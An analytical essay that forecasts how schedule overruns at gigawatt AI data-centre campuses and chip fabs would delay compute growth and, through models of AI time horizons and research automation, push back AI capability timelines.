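Suppose a company approves the money for a campus with one gigawatt of facility power and promises to open it in 24 months. It has its permits and has ordered gas turbines for an on-site power plant. It plans to finish the halls in month 19 and then spend five months installing the computers, in line with Epoch AI's default of 150 days. The forecast uses a separate reference class for each part of the project.

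| Part | Planned | Reference class | Overrun | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls and cooling | Month 19 | Buildings | 32% | Month 25.1 |
| Chips delivered | Month 19 | Purchases of trains | 4% | Month 19.8 |
| Computers installed | 5 months after the halls | Public-sector IT | 24% | Month 31.3 |
| Gas plant | Month 24 | Fossil-fuel plants | 36% | Month 32.6 |

Trains are an odd substitute for chips, but both are repeated units that a buyer orders from a factory. The 4% figure comes from De Reyck and colleagues and rests on only about 20 purchases. The figure matters little here, because if the halls are six months late, the chips could also arrive six months late without causing further delay.

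The choice of reference class matters less when the campus is divided into parts. Applying the British figure of 78% to the installation alone would add less than three months to the date for the computers, whereas applying it to the whole campus gave month 43.

The campus needs both computers and power, so based on the table it would open in month 33. That is still too early, because either part could be ready later than its average. Suppose each is equally likely to be ready six months before or six months after its forecast date, independently of the other. The later of the two is ready in month 26.6, 37.3, 38.6 or 38.6, with equal probability. The average is 35.3, so needing both adds almost three months to the original forecast of 32.6. If the two parts were always early or late together, the average would remain 32.6.

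The forecast should also account for the developer's experience. SemiAnalysis considers inexperienced developers the most likely to fall behind schedule, but that doesn't show how much to adjust the forecast. The next table assumes that an established cloud company's overruns are a quarter smaller than average and a first-time developer's are a quarter larger.

| Developer and stage | Forecast opening |
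|---|---|
| First-time developer, at approval | Month 37 |
| Average developer, at approval | Month 35 |
| Established cloud company, at approval | Month 33 |
| Average developer, on plan in month 12 | Month 30 |

The last row uses progress visible on the site. If the halls and gas plant are both on plan after 12 months, the forecaster applies the overruns only to the remaining work. The computers should then be ready in month 27.4 and the power in month 28.3. If the possible error for each has halved to three months, the campus opens in month 29.6 on average.

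This assumes that delays build up evenly, which they often don't, as DataOne's quickly built shell in New Jersey showed. It would be better to compare the campus with past projects at the same stage. Mariani and colleagues tried something like this with 90 megaprojects, grouping them by performance at the start, midpoint and end, but their method doesn't produce an exact forecast.

Progress on one part of a campus also doesn't help if another part is holding it up. Tom's Hardware reports that satellite images of a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, showed only one building under construction, which is an obvious warning. Finished roofs can be more reassuring than they should be. At Project Jupiter, the power plant site was still bare when the halls were nearly complete. If a campus's plant site is still bare in month 12, and the plant needs its full 24 months plus the usual overrun,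 the campus will open around month 45.

The four overrun percentages are the only measured inputs in this forecast, and they come from other kinds of projects. The 24% is a median, while the other three are means. The planned dates, the choice of classes, the size of the errors and the effect of experience are assumptions.

Real campuses provide a rough check. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene all reached a gigawatt in under 30 months, well before the 35 months forecast for an average developer. Ordinary buildings and power plants may be too pessimistic a reference class, or the fastest campuses may have finished first. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. With Fairwater Wisconsin included, the campuses' average time to a gigawatt was at least 27 months. Giving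 that average the same weight as the forecast would move the average developer's opening up to month 31.

### The chance that everything is on time

A lender may care more about the chance of opening on time than about the average opening date. If the shell, power and chips each have a 70% chance of being on time and are independent, the chance that all three are on time is 0.7³, or about 34%. If they are always either all on time or all late, the chance is 70%. If they are linked in this way half of the time and independent the other half, it is about 52%.

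Whether the delays share a cause also determines whether it is worth fixing only one part. If the delays are independent, guaranteeing on-time chip delivery raises the chance of opening on time from 34% to 49%. If a single cause, such as a lack of money, would delay all three parts, guaranteeing the chips would not improve those odds, because the same cause would still delay the shell and power.

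### From one campus to twenty

Suppose twenty companies each promise a one-gigawatt campus for the same year, and each campus has a 35% chance of slipping into the next year. That rate is plausible for data centres in general. Besides the 26% of projects delayed in 2025, Semafor reports that another 10% quietly changed their target dates, which makes 36% if the two groups don't overlap.

On average, 13 gigawatts will open on time. The uncertainty around that average depends on how closely the delays are linked:

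Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of one-gigawatt sites, p is the chance that each one slips, and ρ is the correlation between the delays at any two sites. If the delays are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 2.1 gigawatts.

Suppose that a shared shortage raises each site's chance of slipping to 75% in one year out of three, and that the chance is 15% in other years. The average chance is still 35%, but the correlation between sites is now about 0.35.

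| How the delays are linked | Average on time | Standard deviation | Chance that less than 10 GW is on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply of equipment for exactly 13 sites | 13 GW | 0 GW | 0% |
| Independent | 13 GW | 2.1 GW | 5% |
| Shared shortage one year in three | 13 GW | 5.9 GW | 33% |
| All slip or none do | 13 GW | 9.5 GW | 35% |

A shortage can make the total across campuses more predictable when the supply of equipment is fixed. If 20 campuses are planned and factories can deliver transformers for exactly 13, then 13 will open and 7 will wait, even though nobody knows which. A shortage makes the total less predictable only when its severity is uncertain, or when the problem reduces capacity at every campus, as a fault in a new chip would.

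Axios blames the 2026 delays on limited power, scarce grid equipment and community opposition. Opposition is mostly local. Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has one of its seven Stargate sites, has banned future data centres. The ban does not directly affect the other six sites.

Adding more sites averages out only the independent delays. Going from 20 sites to 100 reduces the standard deviation from 16% of the average to 7% if the delays are independent, but it stays near 45% with the shared shortage.

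An error in the 35% would also affect every site at once. The reversed headline from the Oxford Smith School showed how easily people can confuse a 35% chance of being late with a 35% chance of being on time. If the true chance of being on time is 35%, only 7 of the 20 gigawatts will open on time on average. That is 6 gigawatts fewer than the earlier average, or almost three times the standard deviation for independent delays. Getting the average rate right therefore matters more than modelling random delays at individual sites.

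Delayed capacity usually still opens later, so the current year's total includes late campuses from the previous year. If 10 gigawatts were due the year before and 3.5 of them slipped by less than a year, 16.5 gigawatts would open in the current year, 13 on time and 3.5 late.

### The largest single site

When a site first reaches a given size depends on the fastest of a few candidates, not on the average one. Suppose five campuses are due to reach a new record size by a certain date, and each has a 35% chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, although on average only 1.75 of the five will be on time. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 35%. If each campus has a 55% chance in a good year and a 15% chance in a bad one, both kinds of year are equally likely, and the campuses are otherwise independent, the chance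 that at least one succeeds is 77%.

Epoch AI's November 2025 projections for five campuses show the same difference between the fastest campus and the rest. The first campus to reach a gigawatt was two months late, while two were still short of a gigawatt a year after the projections. All five missed their projected dates, which would happen 12% of the time if each had an independent 35% chance of meeting its date.

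The largest site can also be overtaken quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Papillion site in Nebraska was the largest in August 2024, with 237 megawatts of IT power, and that New Carlisle was the largest the following June, with 398. In early November 2026 New Carlisle was the largest again, with 1,037 megawatts, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 had 1,246. If the expansion of Colossus 2 had been delayed, the largest site would have been only about 17% smaller.

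## How late campuses and fabs would move AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will gain some ability, such as doing all of an AI company's coding. Many timelines assume that companies will keep getting more compute, so late campuses and fabs should make the forecast dates later. How much later depends on the kind of delay, and on whether companies can make the same progress with less compute than planned.

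### Three kinds of delay

Suppose the world's AI capacity doubles every ten months, as the record for power at a single site does in Epoch AI's data. If everything goes to plan, capacity will be 16 times as large after four doublings, or 40 months.

If every campus opens six months late, capacity reaches that level after 46 months instead of 40. Capacity also reaches every other level six months late, so the delay doesn't grow over time.

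If the world only ever has half of the planned capacity, it is one doubling, or ten months, behind the plan. With 35% of the planned capacity, it is log₂(1/0.35) ≈ 1.5 doublings, or about 15 months, behind.

If all schedules stretch by 34%, including the interval between generations of campuses, capacity doubles every 13.4 months. Four doublings then take 54 months, and the delay grows with each doubling.

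| What happens | Months to two doublings | Months to four | Months to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Every opening slips by six months | 26 | 46 | 86 |
| Half of planned capacity exists | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| 35% of planned capacity exists | 35 | 55 | 95 |
| All schedules stretch by 34% | 27 | 54 | 107 |

These figures are illustrative and can't be derived directly from the overrun statistics. If companies start their later campuses on the planned dates, Foresight's 34% average overrun on a 24-month build would only delay every campus by about eight months. Growth would slow only if each round of building waited for the previous one, for example because investors wanted to see revenue from finished campuses first.

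Estimates that half or 35% of the pipeline opens on time also describe only new capacity. Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts and plans to have 23 a year later. If only half of the 13 new gigawatts open, it has 16.5, or 72% of the plan, and is less than five months behind. If only 35% open, it is about seven months behind. The delay approaches the full 10 or 15 months only if builders miss the same share of their planned additions every year and never catch up. Most late campuses eventually open, so the 10- and 15-month figures fit cancellations better than late openings.

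A single late project matters much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, losing a one-gigawatt campus would put OpenAI a little over a month behind at the ten-month doubling rate. A late fab that would have made 10% of the year's new AI chips would set the world back by less than a month.

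### From compute to time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how late compute would delay AI abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric developed by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

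In the model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A.

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more experimental compute, and β describes how much harder algorithms become to improve as they get better.

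Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the point where A^β grows as fast as E^λ. From then on, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

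They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β, a figure for OpenAI from other research. With these values, a company with only half its planned compute would at first have a horizon about 27% shorter than planned, because it would have less training compute but the same algorithms. With half the experimental compute, its algorithms would gradually fall behind too, and the shortfall would grow to about 46%.

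The evidence for a constant γ is limited. Models in one family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting their horizons against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, mostly by estimating horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for the small and large Llama models having the same training data.

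The test covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. It also used only two families, and the researchers acknowledge that other theories could produce the same straight line.

The model bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025 and in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, the model predicts that AI systems will complete half of one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

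The delay in this projection comes entirely from slower growth in planned spending, not from facilities opening late. But construction delays that slowed compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect in the model.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown. It would be longer still if γ falls as compute grows, which may be why the line flattens. In that case, AI systems would reach a one-week time horizon with a 50% success rate seven years late instead of two.

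### Why the dates are already out of date

The horizon has grown faster since 2024. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the recent doubling time at about four months. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since September 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

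The gap between the two dates is more useful than either date, because it isolates the effect of slower compute growth. But the gap also depends on how fast the horizon was growing before the slowdown. If compute growth halves 24 months from now, then under the model, progress that would have taken one month takes two, so the gap equals the time between the start of the slowdown and the milestone's original date.

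| Distance to the milestone | Horizon doubling time | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six doublings | 7 months | Month 42 | Month 60 | 18 months |
| Six doublings | 4 months | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| Ten doublings | 7 months | Month 70 | Month 116 | 46 months |
| Ten doublings | 4 months | Month 40 | Month 56 | 16 months |

At the faster rate, AI systems would reach the nearer milestone before the slowdown began. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has less reason to worry about delays to campuses due in 2029 than someone who expects slow progress.

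The horizon's acceleration is also a problem for the model, because faster compute growth doesn't obviously explain it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, suggests that the horizon sped up because companies began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies can't keep increasing it at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, the horizon should return towards its older trend, and the delays would be closer to those in the seven-month rows.

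### What could replace the missing compute

The model leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues added them, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring makes little difference.

AI systems could add much more research labour than hiring does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that once AI systems can do a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effective labour force by 1/(1 − f). Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the multiplier from 2 to 100, equivalent to having 50 times as many researchers.

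How much compute those researchers could replace depends on the weight of labour in research. If a is that weight and L is labour, a standard formula for the combined input is:

Research input = E^(1−a) × L^a

A company that loses half of its experimental compute needs 2^((1−a)/a) times as much labour to maintain its research speed.

| Weight of labour | Where the figure comes from | Labour needed to replace half the experimental compute |
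|---|---|---|
| 12% | Low end of METR's range | 161 times as much |
| 35% | High end of METR's range | 3.6 times as much |
| 67% | OpenAI estimate used by Whitfill and colleagues | 1.4 times as much |

These estimates differ widely. A 50-fold increase in labour would be more than enough at a weight of 35%, but far too little at 12%. METR found that the weight of labour had little effect on its own dates, because labour and compute both grow quickly in its model. The weight would matter more if compute were badly delayed.

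Extra researchers also can't replace the compute a company needs for the final training run, except by finding more efficient algorithms. AIs that do research also need chips to run on. In METR's fastest scenarios, each human or AI coder has much less compute to work with than today.

Algorithms will presumably keep getting more efficient even if campuses are late. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold, and METR assumes 5-fold. A company with half of its planned training compute could make up the difference with about seven months of efficiency gains at the 3.5-fold rate, or about five months at the 5-fold rate.

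A shortage of compute would not stop progress, because algorithms would keep improving. But timelines already include those improvements, and counting them again would make the delay look smaller than it is. Only improvements beyond the forecast would offset the missing compute, and researchers with less compute for experiments would probably find fewer of them.

A company short of compute can also protect its training runs by giving them a larger share of what it has. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a projection for the AI 2027 scenario, has the leading company spending about 20% of its compute on training runs and 20% on serving customers in 2027. If only half of the planned compute arrived, the company could keep its training runs at their planned size by raising their share to 40%. If it took the whole difference from customers, it could no longer serve them and would lose the revenue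 that helps pay for the next campus. Taking it from experiments would slow research. The company couldn't keep raising the training share indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that this kind of shift could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two more years. A short delay might therefore not affect the next generation of models.

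The leading companies can also take compute from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. If late campuses left the world 30% short of its planned total, a company that had expected a 15% share could still get all the compute it had planned on by raising its share to about 21%. It would have to outbid other users, as Anthropic did when it rented all of Colossus 1.

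Companies also can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely by outbidding others. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow theirs 33% faster than the total. Within five years they have about 80% of it, and after that they can only grow as fast as the world's supply. Until then, late construction delays the first company to reach a given ability by less than the world total suggests, while the companies it outbids fall further behind.

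### How current forecasts treat compute supply

METR's model assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, with annual growth down to 1.25-fold by 2058. The median date at which AI systems do 99% of AI research is in 2032. METR tested how this date changes with other assumptions, such as how quickly software gets harder to improve, but did not vary the path of compute. It concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". METR's definition of a wall includes slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030.

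The AI Futures Project uses projected compute growth as an input to its model. When it revised the model in December 2025, it assumed slower growth in both compute and staff, which made its predicted date for a superhuman AI coder about a year later. Taking experimental compute into account added roughly another year. These are among the few published estimates of how much compute affects a timeline, though the first estimate also includes the effect of slower hiring.

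The group has since shortened its forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Campuses take about two years to build, so most of those that could contribute to such a system by mid-2028 were already under construction in late 2026. Late openings could therefore delay the automated coder by months, but probably not by several years. New fabs matter more to later milestones, because they take longer to build.

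In a later update, the AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". A turbine shortage would presumably count as a technical limit, but a state moratorium or a lawsuit over an air permit probably would not, so anyone who expects many of those should add time to the forecast. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, calls the compute inputs "somewhat rough". Nobody had updated them since December, and he had since come to expect more spending on data centres. Outdated compute figures can therefore make a timeline too long as well as too short.

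Other forecasts estimate compute from the supply chain. Dean multiplied expected annual growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold) by growth in chip production (1.65-fold). He expected packaging and memory to limit production. On these figures, compute grows about 2.25-fold a year and reaches the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips worldwide by the end of 2027. He then calculated that these chips would need 62 gigawatts of power. Because he derived power demand from the number of chips, a missing substation can't lower his compute forecast.

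That omission can matter a lot. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s to be available at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. An extra three months between sale and operation would have cut working compute by a quarter.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, projects that compute growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Slower growth would make the delay from a compute shortfall much longer. At 1.25-fold a year, compute takes about 37 months to double, so having only half of the planned compute would mean a delay of more than three years instead of ten months. A uniform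 six-month slip would still mean a six-month delay.

Epoch AI has mostly treated supply as an upper limit on compute. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that power and chip supplies would allow. Its *AI in 2030* concluded that compute would probably keep growing at its existing rate until 2030, and listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not. An upper limit can rule out impossible plans, but a campus or fab planned well within that limit can still open a year late.

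*GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of AI and the economy, links investment to effective compute, and effective compute to automation. Epoch AI's article on lead times says that GATE doesn't explicitly model waits that have to happen one after another.

None of these forecasts includes a distribution of schedule overruns. The lead-times article comes closest to modelling construction delay. It puts the wait at almost nothing for rented chips, half a year for purchased chips, one to two years for a data centre and four to five years for a new fab. From these figures, it estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035.

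Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so the lead time rises by less than two years. The total delay is five years because investors check the returns on each expansion before paying for the next, so the waits add up. A 34% overrun slows growth in the same way. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* also treats investors as the limit, arguing that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

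So far, investors have been less patient than the lead-times article assumed. Companies have started new campuses before finishing the previous ones, and OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, not 2.2-fold. Some lead times have also turned out shorter. The article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion campus, but in June 2026 Epoch projected that it would be running at large scale by January 2028. If lenders became more cautious, though, the waits could still start to add up.

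Forecasters currently have to add construction delay by hand. Whitfill and colleagues' website converts any compute path into a time-horizon forecast, so a forecaster can compare the planned path with a delayed one. In their model, an eight-month slip in all compute delays every later milestone by about eight months. Stretching the compute schedule by 34% lengthens a horizon doubling time of four months to 5.4, so a milestone six doublings away arrives after 32 months instead of 24.
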